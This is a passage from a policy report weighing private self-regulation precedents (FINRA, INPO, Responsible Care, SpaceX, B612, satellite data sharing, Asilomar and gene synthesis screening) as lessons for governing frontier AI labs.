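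Membership may have reduced accidents. Economists later corrected for which firms chose to join and estimated that, from 1988 to 2001, members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents, with estimates of the reduction ranging from 0.66 to 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. If both results are right, members worked hardest on the danger that hurt them most, since an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbours.

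After critics complained that nobody checked the members, the association required certification by outsiders from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

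Neither result proves that the effect was zero, but it could plausibly be small because a certifier can confirm that a company follows its management system without asking how much it emits. The auditors under the White House accord, who are to check whether a lab's controls are "operating as intended", could have the same problem.

### What separates the three

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), as planned |
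| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | About 3,200 firms | 26 utilities, all the operators | About 160 of some 1,500 chemical firms | Three founding companies |
| Can a firm stay out? | Rarely | In theory, but it would probably lose its insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks? | Its own examiners | Its own staff and rival operators | Members themselves, then outside certifiers | Auditors who meet its standards |
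| Heaviest penalty used | Expulsion | Shutdown, through the NRC | Gentle pressure | Not announced |
| Public authority behind it | SEC | NRC | None for the code itself | None |
| Did law follow? | Law came first | A federal regulator already existed | Congress ordered chemical accident rules in 1990 | Too early to tell |

A shared reputation is enough to lead an industry to found a body to police itself, but Responsible Care shows that it isn't enough to make members change. The chemical firms had been as frightened by Bhopal as the utilities were by Three Mile Island. But Responsible Care had 160 members, and hundreds of firms were outside it, so a company could reasonably expect its lax practices to go unnoticed. A utility could not expect this, because it was one of just 26 whose chief executives met every year to see one another's grades.

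Self-regulation can work with many members. FINRA has thousands, but it can make up for this with compulsory membership. FINRA and INPO are also both backed by public authorities that can punish firms themselves. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". King later added, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the threat can come from campaigning organisations as well as governments, and that good programmes have a process for changing their own rules.

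A body that sets safety standards should also stay out of lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while opposing regulations that would have raised its members' costs. One industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government had adopted many of them as federal rules, so those rules had the same weaknesses. INPO, by contrast, works only on safety and does not speak for the industry.

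### Why AI companies would find it harder

Ellis (2015), who knows INPO better than most, doubts that other industries can copy it. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* notes that American utilities were all changed by the same crisis, served separate regions, used essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. Frontier AI has few companies, which helps, but it lacks most of these advantages.

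The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. A utility in Ohio gained no customers when one in Pennsylvania had to close a reactor, but an AI lab might gain customers when a rival has an accident. Suppose six labs each have $10 billion in annual revenue, and an accident at one of them drives away a tenth of the industry's business. Total revenue falls from $60 billion to $54 billion. If the lab that had the accident is left with $4 billion, the other five still share $50 billion, the same as before, so they have no financial reason to police it. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, its rivals kept selling theirs.

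In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. But he also thinks that the race for market share works against self-policing, and that insurers would restrain the labs effectively only if the law intervened. Taylor and Wolak's comparison with finance is discouraging too. Banks did little to restrain one another before 2008, partly because the economy depends on banks, so nobody would close them all. As the economy comes to depend on AI, the labs will become less like nuclear plants and more like banks.

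INPO's methods would also need changes. Engineers from rival utilities make up much of each inspection team, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers study its training methods, so an AI body would need inspectors with no ties to a competitor. Inspections every two years would be far too infrequent for companies that release new models every few months. Inspectors would also have less data to work with. Nuclear plants have long records of shutdowns and outages, and chemical plants must report their emissions, but AI companies have only recently begun to report incidents.

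SAFA could still use INPO's simplest tool without waiting for a law, by grading each lab and showing the results to all the chief executives in one room. But when the owner of Peach Bottom ignored INPO, a federal regulator could close the plant. SAFA would have no such regulator to turn to unless Congress created one.

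## What does the record of private space organisations show?

Private space organisations have done well at building things that customers pay for, and badly at raising money for protection that everyone would share. People who cite them as precedents usually mean SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, and sometimes the B612 Foundation, a charity that tried to build a telescope to find dangerous asteroids. Both began with disappointment in NASA. Musk wanted a journey that the government wasn't providing, while B612 wanted to reduce a danger that it thought the government was neglecting. B612 is therefore the closer parallel to a private substitute in AI. Complaints about weak regulation arise elsewhere in the space business, over passenger safety and satellite collisions, but they didn't motivate either organisation.

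### SpaceX and the missing trip to Mars

In the Stanford eCorner talk *Opportunities in Space* (2003), Musk said he had been trying to work out why space travel had stalled since Apollo. He told WIRED (2012) that he had looked on NASA's website for the date of its Mars landing and found no schedule.

Elon Musk first thought that NASA lacked money and that public enthusiasm would bring it more. To build that enthusiasm, he planned Mars Oasis, a small robotic lander that would grow plants on Mars, for $15 million to $20 million. This was closer to lobbying for NASA than to founding a substitute for it. But the cheapest American rocket cost about $50 million, and after three trips to Moscow he judged a deal for a refurbished Russian missile too risky. He then asked a group of engineers whether they could build a cheaper rocket, and founded SpaceX.

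SpaceX has changed the space industry. In its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it reports launching more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit worldwide every year since 2023. Its launches rose from 98 in 2023 to 170 in 2025. But it has not landed anything on Mars, and as of June 2026, Starship, the rocket meant to go there, had yet to deliver a payload to orbit. According to mceglowski's *Musk on Mars*, Musk turned from settling Mars to building cities on the Moon in February 2026.

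SpaceX also needed the government it was supposed to outdo, and might well have closed without NASA. Musk founded the company just before NASA expanded its use of commercial space companies (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2020). In 2006 NASA agreed to pay up to $278 million towards a cargo service for the International Space Station. SpaceX's first three rockets failed, and the fourth reached orbit in September 2008, when the company was almost out of money. That December NASA ordered twelve cargo flights for $1.6 billion.

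In 2011 NASA estimated that developing the Falcon 9 rocket by its traditional methods would have cost about $4 billion, whereas SpaceX put its own cost at about $300 million. NASA's figure came from a cost model, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a large error in the estimate. SpaceX's early success was partly due to NASA, which changed how it bought things by paying a fixed price for a result and leaving the design to the company.

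The US government's share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 25.2% in 2023 to 20.9% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). But SpaceX's revenue from the government grew from about $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion. The 2025 share would be about a quarter without the AI and social media businesses that SpaceX absorbed in 2026, assuming the government bought little from them.

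SpaceX and the US government now depend on each other. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion to track aircraft from orbit (Space Systems Command, *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*). In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft taking astronauts to the space station, but he reversed himself within hours. In 2022 he had refused to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Governments normally make such decisions. Under the share structure that SpaceX described to investors, Musk alone can elect a majority of its board.

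Frequent launches have also put the public at risk. In January 2025 a Starship broke up over the Caribbean, and airliners had to avoid the debris. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, has since accepted more of this risk by dropping a rolling limit meant to protect aircraft as launches increased (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). A month later it proposed new rules on aborting flights and on reentry, ahead of a wider overhaul of licensing in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*).

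### A telescope that donors would not pay for

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres by 2020, according to Physics Today's *NASA ends support of asteroid-hunting Sentinel project* (2015). An asteroid of that size could destroy a city or a small country. NASA relied mostly on ground-based telescopes, which can't look towards the Sun, and expected to miss the deadline.

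The B612 Foundation, led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced in 2012 that it would build a space telescope called Sentinel. The telescope would circle the Sun near the orbit of Venus and look outwards to see asteroids that daylight hides from Earth. B612 expected to launch it in December 2016 and to cover the cost of about $450 million entirely from donations.

NASA signed an agreement to let B612 use its Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, and to help analyse the data. Scientific American valued this help at roughly $30 million if B612 met its milestones, but neither side would pay the other.

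B612 missed them all. According to SpaceNews, its revenue was about $1.2 million in 2012 and a little over $1.6 million in 2013, and it spent most of that on salaries, consultants and other expenses. Sentinel needed $30 million to $40 million a year, roughly 20 times B612's 2013 revenue. In August 2015, after six months of discussions, NASA ended the agreement, having spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on it. B612 said it would carry on, but by 2017 it had turned to the idea of a group of much smaller spacecraft, and it never built Sentinel.

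B612 compared its fundraising to that for a museum or a university building. People who give to a museum can visit it and see their names on the wall, and the city around it benefits most. A donor to Sentinel would have bought a tiny reduction in a rare risk, shared with eight billion people. This is a nearly pure public-goods problem, and B612 didn't overcome it even with an astronaut's reputation and a good design.

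NASA is now building a telescope of this kind, an infrared space telescope called NEO Surveyor. In 2022 NASA committed about $1.2 billion to it, with a launch by June 2028. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had proposed the mission, then called NEOCam, several years before B612 announced Sentinel, so the idea did not originate with B612.

B612 may still have helped by keeping Congress's attention on the subject, including through Lu's testimony in 2013. But an asteroid had just exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, which probably did more to persuade legislators. A National Academies panel also recommended an infrared space telescope in 2019. B612 therefore seems to have had a small influence on NEO Surveyor, and nothing in the record suggests that the mission depended on it.

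B612 behaved well when a public alternative appeared. Its spokeswoman said in 2015 that it had announced Sentinel only because nobody else was solving the problem, and that it would fully support anyone who did. OpenAI's Charter contains a similar promise to help a rival, but B612 had far less to lose by keeping its promise. The foundation has since found cheaper work that suits a charity, such as using a new algorithm in 2022 to discover 104 asteroids in old telescope images.

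### Passengers who fly at their own risk

The FAA protects people on the ground and in other aircraft from rockets, but since 2004 Congress has barred it from regulating the safety of the people on board (FAA, *Human Space Flight*). The ban is known as the "learning period" because Congress meant to give a young industry time to experiment. A company must tell its customers that the flight is risky and that the government has not certified the spacecraft, and customers then decide whether to fly.

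Despite the ban, the FAA may restrict a design feature or practice that has already caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*.

Congress first set the ban to last eight years but has extended it several times, and it now ends on 1 January 2028. Supporters of an extension argue that regulation should follow voluntary standards agreed by the industry (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They have a point, since early rules could have fixed the wrong design in place. But the companies that would have to obey the rules also write the standards, so they can strengthen the case for another extension by working slowly. In September 2023 the FAA said that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. Industry groups disagreed, and Congress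 sided with them.

Passengers may also have to wait years after the end date for protection. The FAA estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years to publish a final rule, according to Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. If it started in January 2028, the rule would come out in about 2033, almost thirty years after the learning period began. The wait may be shorter, because a committee of 25 people from the FAA and companies including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic began preparing recommendations in 2023 (FLYING's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*).

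Voluntary guidance has only partly filled the gap. The FAA published recommended practices in 2014 and updated them in 2023, and a committee at the standards organisation ASTM International has written standards, including one on how suborbital vehicles should tolerate failures, but companies don't have to follow either. NASA has probably done more for the safety of passengers on SpaceX's Dragon, because it insisted on certifying the capsule before its own astronauts flew in it, and private customers ride in the same design. The companies selling suborbital trips had no customer with similar requirements.

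The worst accident in flight came on 31 October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test over California. The breakup killed the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, who had unlocked the tail's braking system too early. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the craft against a single human error. It also criticised the FAA, which had waived some of its own requirements for analysing hazards. About a year later, Congress extended the learning period to 2023.

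In 2022 a Blue Origin rocket failed with no one aboard. The capsule's escape system worked, and the FAA required 21 corrective actions before the company could fly again. The FAA could require them because it licenses the launch, even though it can't write rules for passenger safety.

No paying passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight by the end of 2025, after roughly fifty flights with people on board. That is weak evidence of safety, because even with a 2% chance of a death on each flight, fifty flights in a row would pass without one 36% of the time.

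Congress has also limited what a launch company can lose from damage to outsiders. The company must insure against such damage up to the largest loss the FAA considers probable, and the government covers claims above that up to a much higher limit. The December 2024 defence bill extended both this cover and the learning period to September 2028 (SpaceNews). Companies pay no fee for the government's cover, but they would under Trout's scheme for AI.

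### Keeping satellites apart

In February 2009, a working American satellite owned by Iridium hit a dead Russian one, creating about 2,000 trackable pieces of debris. The US military warns satellite operators of close approaches. It now tracks some 47,000 objects in space, according to Torch's *US Space Command begins dual-track operations of spaceflight safety services*.

Those warnings are limited because radar can show where a satellite is, but only its operator knows where it will go next. In 2009 Intelsat, SES and Inmarsat, three large satellite companies, founded the Space Data Association to share this information. Members send their satellites' planned paths to a common centre, which compares them and warns both owners if two paths come too close. Because the members competed for customers, they had the centre keep each company's data confidential.

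A pool like this works fully only when both satellites in a possible collision belong to members. If members own 60% of all satellites, that is true of only 36% of possible pairs. The association's members mostly operated large satellites in high, geostationary orbits, where a few companies own a large share of the satellites. It had little influence over operators in low orbits, which have since become crowded, and it has never been able to make anyone join.

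The Consortium for Execution of Rendezvous and Servicing Operations, or CONFERS, deals with spacecraft that approach others to refuel or repair them. The US defence research agency DARPA paid to start it in 2017, because a badly run approach could cause a collision or look like an attack. Its members agreed on principles and recommended practices within two years, and an international standard based on this work followed in 2022, though the state had paid for the first draft of the rules. Companies have carried out only a handful of servicing missions, too few to show whether the rules prevent accidents.

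The public alternative is the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which the Commerce Department is building to take over routine warnings from the military. It had ten users in September 2024. By June 2026 it had 52, along with the British and Australian governments, and covered more than 11,125 satellites, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *"Pilot User" Map*. *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reports more than 70 users in August, but uncertain funding still kept the system in pilot mode. An executive order in December 2025 deleted an earlier promise that basic warnings would be free, according to SpaceNexus' *TraCSS User Fees*.

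SpaceX has built a rival called Stargaze. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) reports that it spots other objects with the small cameras that Starlink satellites use to orient themselves. It can warn operators within minutes, compared with an industry standard of several hours. SpaceX opened it to outsiders on 25 August 2026. The service draws on about 30,000 cameras and 30 million observations a day, and is free to operators who share their satellites' planned movements (donmcgee (2026), in *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*).

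SpaceX has a good commercial reason to provide services that also protect other operators' satellites. It operates roughly 9,600 satellites, about two-thirds of all those working. Suppose a warning service costs $10 million a year and prevents $18 million of expected damage, spread evenly over all satellites. An operator with two-thirds of them would save $12 million, enough to justify paying for the whole service itself, while one with 1% would save only $180,000. A dominant firm can therefore supply a public good that many small firms would not.

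Relying on SpaceX has drawbacks. Stargaze covers only the lower orbits. Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, has asked who is assessing it independently, and worries that anyone who disputes its data will have to prove it wrong (ISS Tracker's *Stargazing into the future of SSA*). Richard DalBello, who used to run the office responsible for TraCSS, welcomed Stargaze but wants a neutral public system that doesn't depend on one operator's incentives or terms of service. SpaceX has also agreed to give the military its observations in exchange for data from a more precise military catalogue, and rival tracking companies fear that this will put them at a disadvantage. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026) notes that the agreement is not public and that the companies had no evidence of any effect yet.

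The Trump administration had already tried to cancel TraCSS in its 2026 budget request, arguing that private companies were ready to do the job.

### What carries over to AI

SpaceX is good evidence that a determined founder can build something faster and more cheaply than a government would, though that part of the AI founders' project was never much in doubt. It is little evidence of whether a private company will restrain itself or its rivals, since SpaceX didn't set out to do either. Its history does support the worry that a safety-focused lab could, if it succeeds, end up holding powers no one planned to give it.

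NASA's role applies better to AI. It shaped a private industry without a new statute by paying for results and certifying the capsule its own astronauts would use. Governments buy a lot of AI and could likewise require an independent audit before buying a model. This would cover only the models that companies sell to governments.

B612's failure to fund its space telescope suggests that an AI safety body could also fail if it needs hundreds of millions of dollars and has no customers. Evaluators such as METR cost much less than a space telescope, and AI has attracted far richer donors than asteroids have. But testing costs rise as models do longer tasks, and a charity that can't afford the computing power has to accept it from the labs.

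In principle, the learning period is the part of the space record that applies least well to AI, because space tourists agree to the risk and the victims of an AI disaster would not. Even the American law most friendly to the space industry kept public control over dangers to bystanders. But the same politics could easily recur with AI. Congress readily postponed the learning period's fixed expiry date each time the industry said it wasn't ready, including after a fatal crash.

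Satellite operators also have a stronger reason to cooperate than AI labs do. A collision destroys property on both sides and leaves debris in orbits they both use, so sharing data protects the company that shares it. Even so, everyone in low orbit got access to fast warnings only when a company with two-thirds of the satellites offered them. No AI lab would bear close to two-thirds of the damage from an AI disaster.

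## What does the record of private biosecurity bodies show?

Biologists in the 1970s, and later the companies that make synthetic DNA, wrote safety rules before any government did. Both times, the US government later adopted much of what they had written. This took sixteen months for the biologists' rules. The companies agreed on a common way of checking orders in 2009, but a binding US requirement of the same kind will not fully apply until October 2027.

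### The scientists who paused their own experiments

In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. The following February about 150 people, most of them researchers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

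The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines along the lines of Asilomar's recommendations in June 1976. For almost two years before that, the scientists' voluntary restraint took the place of a government rule. But Berg's group never meant to replace the government. Its 1974 letter asked NIH to set up a committee and write guidelines. The Asilomar conference mostly produced a first draft of those guidelines, and the NIH committee met the day after it closed.

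The NIH guidelines, whose text came from the Asilomar conference, bound only researchers with NIH money, who could lose it by ignoring them. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, so for them the guidelines remained a substitute for public regulation. In the late 1970s Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research, some of which would have covered companies too. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. Asilomar may therefore have helped to prevent a stricter public rule.

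Nobody knows how much harm the pause in recombinant DNA experiments prevented, because the dangers turned out to be smaller than Berg's group had feared, and NIH soon began relaxing the guidelines. The Asilomar conference is better evidence that experts can pause their work when they are few, depend on the same funder and lose no customers by waiting. Its organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so it did not address deliberate misuse, the danger that worries people about synthetic DNA.

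### How DNA companies check an order

A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, but somebody could try to order the genes of a dangerous virus or the genes for a toxin. Screening is meant to prevent that. The company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it.

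Screening DNA orders is meant to stop customers from causing harm, whereas an AI company also has to worry about what its own models do. Screening is therefore more like the filters that AI companies use against biological misuse than their attempts to keep agents inside a test environment.

Two events made the danger easier to imagine. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made a live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a Guardian journalist got a company to send a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, to a house in London. A few companies already screened orders, but many did so inconsistently or not at all, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

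That summer seven companies formed a consortium to make misuse less likely and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. They feared the wrong kind of regulation as well as too little. Their bad example was a 2004 law against making smallpox, whose definition was so broad that it arguably covered the harmless virus used in the vaccine. The consortium agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

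In 2009 the gene synthesis industry nearly settled on a weaker standard. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers then proposed a faster, cheaper check that compared orders with a preselected, continually updated list and involved no human experts. Critics said the proposal was less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. On 19 November those two manufacturers and three other companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol very similar to the German code.

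Under the protocol, members do five things:

- They compare every order with databases of regulated pathogens and with wider public collections of sequences. An expert reviews any match, and the company accepts the order, investigates the customer further or refuses.
- They verify customers' identities, and ask for the intended use if the sequence is a regulated one.
- They keep records for eight years.
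- They refuse and report suspicious orders.
- They obey the export and pathogen laws that already apply.

The consortium has said its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Independent accounts are vaguer, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* credits the members with a majority of the global market. Both descriptions overstate the protection, because a few large companies can hold most of the capacity while many small ones stay outside the consortium, and a dangerous buyer needs only one seller.

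### Why a careful company loses orders

A laboratory gets the same DNA whether or not the company screens orders, and a company that doesn't screen may be quicker and ask fewer questions. Screening protects the general public, who aren't buying the DNA, so customers have little reason to pay extra for it.

Screening also takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. As an invented example, suppose 2% of orders need an expert's attention and each takes two hours at $100 an hour. That adds an average of $4 to the cost of each order. When a gene sells for $400, this is 1% of the price. When it sells for $40, it is 10%, which could be the company's whole profit. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* identifies the same problem and attributes it to the labour cost of the specialists who assess flagged orders. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*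 (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall 2017) reported doubts about whether voluntary screening could continue.

Screening can reduce a company's risk of prosecution for supplying the wrong customer. It can also help prevent a disaster traced to mail-order DNA, but such a disaster would damage every seller, so each company can leave prevention to others. Joining the consortium brought few extra orders, because for most of its history hardly any large buyer required membership.

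### Making screening free

Two newer nonprofit projects try to reduce the cost of screening DNA orders carefully. SecureDNA grew out of a project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019. Its software automates the screening and aims for very few false alarms, which take up experts' time. It compares orders with a database of hazards while both are encrypted, so the DNA company doesn't reveal its customers' designs and nobody can read the list of hazards. The software also returns a signed, timestamped record of the check, according to the project's own technical paper, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

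The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) opened in 2024, four years after the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, called for a common international tool. IBBIS offers free, open-source screening software.

Free screening software removes only part of the cost, because someone still has to check whether a flagged customer is genuine, and companies can choose not to install it. The tools matter more because they make it easier for a government to require screening, by lowering what it costs small companies. An AI standards body could do something similar by writing the tests it wants labs to run and releasing them for free. SecureDNA's signed record is also an example of proof that an auditor could use without seeing a company's secrets.

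### Tests of voluntary screening

In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt published a test of 38 DNA companies. They ordered material that they believed a good screening system should stop, and 36 of the companies were willing to supply it. Twelve of the 38 belonged to the IGSC, so at least ten IGSC members were willing to supply the material.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened the sequences and the customers correctly. Both sides could be right, since a company can follow a protocol exactly and still ship something the researchers consider dangerous. The test is strong evidence that the standard was too weak, but weaker evidence about whether members broke it. It also can't show how the companies would have treated a stranger with no university affiliation. Neither side was neutral,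 since the consortium was defending its own members and Esvelt founded the SecureDNA Foundation, which promotes a different way of screening.

In another test, reported in October 2025, scientists from Microsoft, IBBIS, two large DNA companies and several other organisations found that some screening tools missed dangerous sequences designed with the help of AI. They wrote a software patch, and in a second round the tools flagged all but 3%. Private cooperation worked well here, probably because the companies that had to fix the tools had helped find the fault.

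Interviews give a less dramatic picture. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) contacted 56 DNA companies and other organisations, and 18 took part. Fourteen of these were IGSC members and another was the consortium itself. Participants said they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but companies differed in how sensitive their methods were and how they monitored their own performance, which Kane and Parker blamed on the absence of standardised oversight. The companies that declined to take part may well be worse at screening. The same bias affects METR's reviews of AI labs, because the labs volunteer for them.

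The consortium has never had a good way to measure how well its members' screening works. By 2019 it was testing new applicants' systems on a set of sequences. But each company builds its own system and keeps the details private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether one was good enough, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. In 2024 the consortium turned a working group into a separate body to produce common test sets. That body had issued none by the summer of 2026, nearly seventeen years after the protocol. Governments hadn't helped, because they had been unclear about which sequences companies should flag.

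Private funders now have more exact targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the goals of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The share of companies that screen is a better measure than the share of capacity. If 80% of sellers refused suspicious buyers and reported them to the police, a buyer who approached sellers at random would be refused and reported four times, on average, before a sale. At 95%, it would be nineteen times. This only works if companies report, which many find hard because customers need to trust them with commercial secrets.

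### From guidance to law

In December 2006 an advisory board told the US government to require common screening standards and to let federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. A working group that met from June 2007 instead preferred voluntary guidance, which the government could update easily and which needed no regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), eight days after the IGSC's announcement, and the final version in October 2010. Some in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than the one companies had already adopted.

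HHS had promised regular reviews, but it took thirteen years to publish a revised version. The table lists the main measures since 2010.

| Date | Measure | Who is bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2010, revised October 2023 | US guidance | Nobody |
| August 2022 | California law on university purchasing | California State University, which must write rules for buying DNA |
| April 2024 | US framework | Federally funded researchers, from April 2025 |
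| October 2024 | UK guidance | Nobody |
| December 2025 | EU Biotech Act (proposed) | Every seller in the EU, if adopted |
| January 2026 | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (US Senate bill) | Every seller in the US, if passed |
| November 2026 | US national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, fully from October 2027 |

The 2024 framework barely took effect. It came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which singled out the use of AI in biology as a risk. The framework's purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within three months, but they took eighteen. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who didn't know which rules applied to them.

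The replacement, published on 5 November 2026, is much stronger than the 2024 framework, which let companies declare that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set the standards, verify the screening systems and test them with simulated attacks, while HHS publishes a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

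Private laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the U.S. DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete against those that skip safeguards. NIST's duties also depend on money that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions gathered by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

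The public list of approved suppliers creates a smaller problem. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through, and the list reduces that uncertainty. A law covering every seller would remove the problem.

Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would do that. If they don't pass by January, the new Congress will have to start again. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a rule for its whole market would also bind many foreign companies. The EU's proposal would fine companies up to 5% of their worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. Britain's guidance has no comparable enforcement. China has no national screening policy, although BGI, one of its largest providers, belongs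 to the IGSC.

### Did the protocol delay the law?

The case that the industry's voluntary screening delayed a law rests mostly on the years after 2010. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that companies widely followed the voluntary guidance. An official who read that could reasonably have turned to something more urgent. The same report recommended tying federal research money to screening, and the government didn't act on this until 2023. If the industry had done nothing, another embarrassing newspaper story might have led to a law sooner.

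But the government rejected a mandate in 2007, two years before the protocol existed. The earlier consortium may have made that decision easier, though the working group's stated reasons were flexibility and the burden of creating a regulator. Later delays also had other causes. HHS began a review in 2018 and let it lapse, and the change of president in 2025 added another eighteen months. Countries where the consortium had less influence didn't act faster, and in 2024 no country legally required screening.

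An early law might also have been a poor one. The 2006 advisory board found that scientists disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence, and a 2010 National Academies study concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Waiting probably did little harm then. It did more harm after 2015, when companies had years of experience and it was obvious how to enforce a law.

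The protocol gave lawmakers something to copy. California told its universities to consider the IGSC's criteria, and the 2026 policy has the same main parts: checks on sequences and customers, reports to the authorities, and records kept for eight years. The government had to add independent verification and penalties, which the consortium lacked. Companies had shown over years of screening that they could check orders and stay in business, but this gave officials no measure of how well they checked them.

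The consortium's political influence on legislation may have been as important as its technical work. Companies that paid for screening while rivals undercut them had a commercial reason to want it required of everyone, and large American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes their case to conservatives by arguing that a mandate would mostly codify what responsible companies already do. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) added support from researchers, security experts and former White House officials in June, five months before the new policy.

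I think the protocol did more to prepare for a law than to delay one, though one case can't settle the question. If that's right, a private AI standard would be more likely to lead to a law when it burdened its members in ways their rivals avoided. A standard that required only what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do would give them little reason to want it imposed on their competitors.

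## What does the record of private internet governance show?

Private bodies run much of the internet, but they have enforced safety rules only where someone controlled something others needed. In the clearest example, web browser makers have driven several companies out of the business of issuing security certificates, though no law required it. Bodies that could only recommend a security standard have waited decades for people to adopt it.

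Few founders of private internet institutions were replacing a government they expected to fail. The US government chose a private body to run domain names, and British internet companies set up a hotline for illegal images under threat from the police. The closest example of a private substitute is the CVE Foundation, which some cybersecurity specialists launched in 2025 when American funding for a public catalogue of software flaws nearly ran out.

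### Standards that spread because computers must connect

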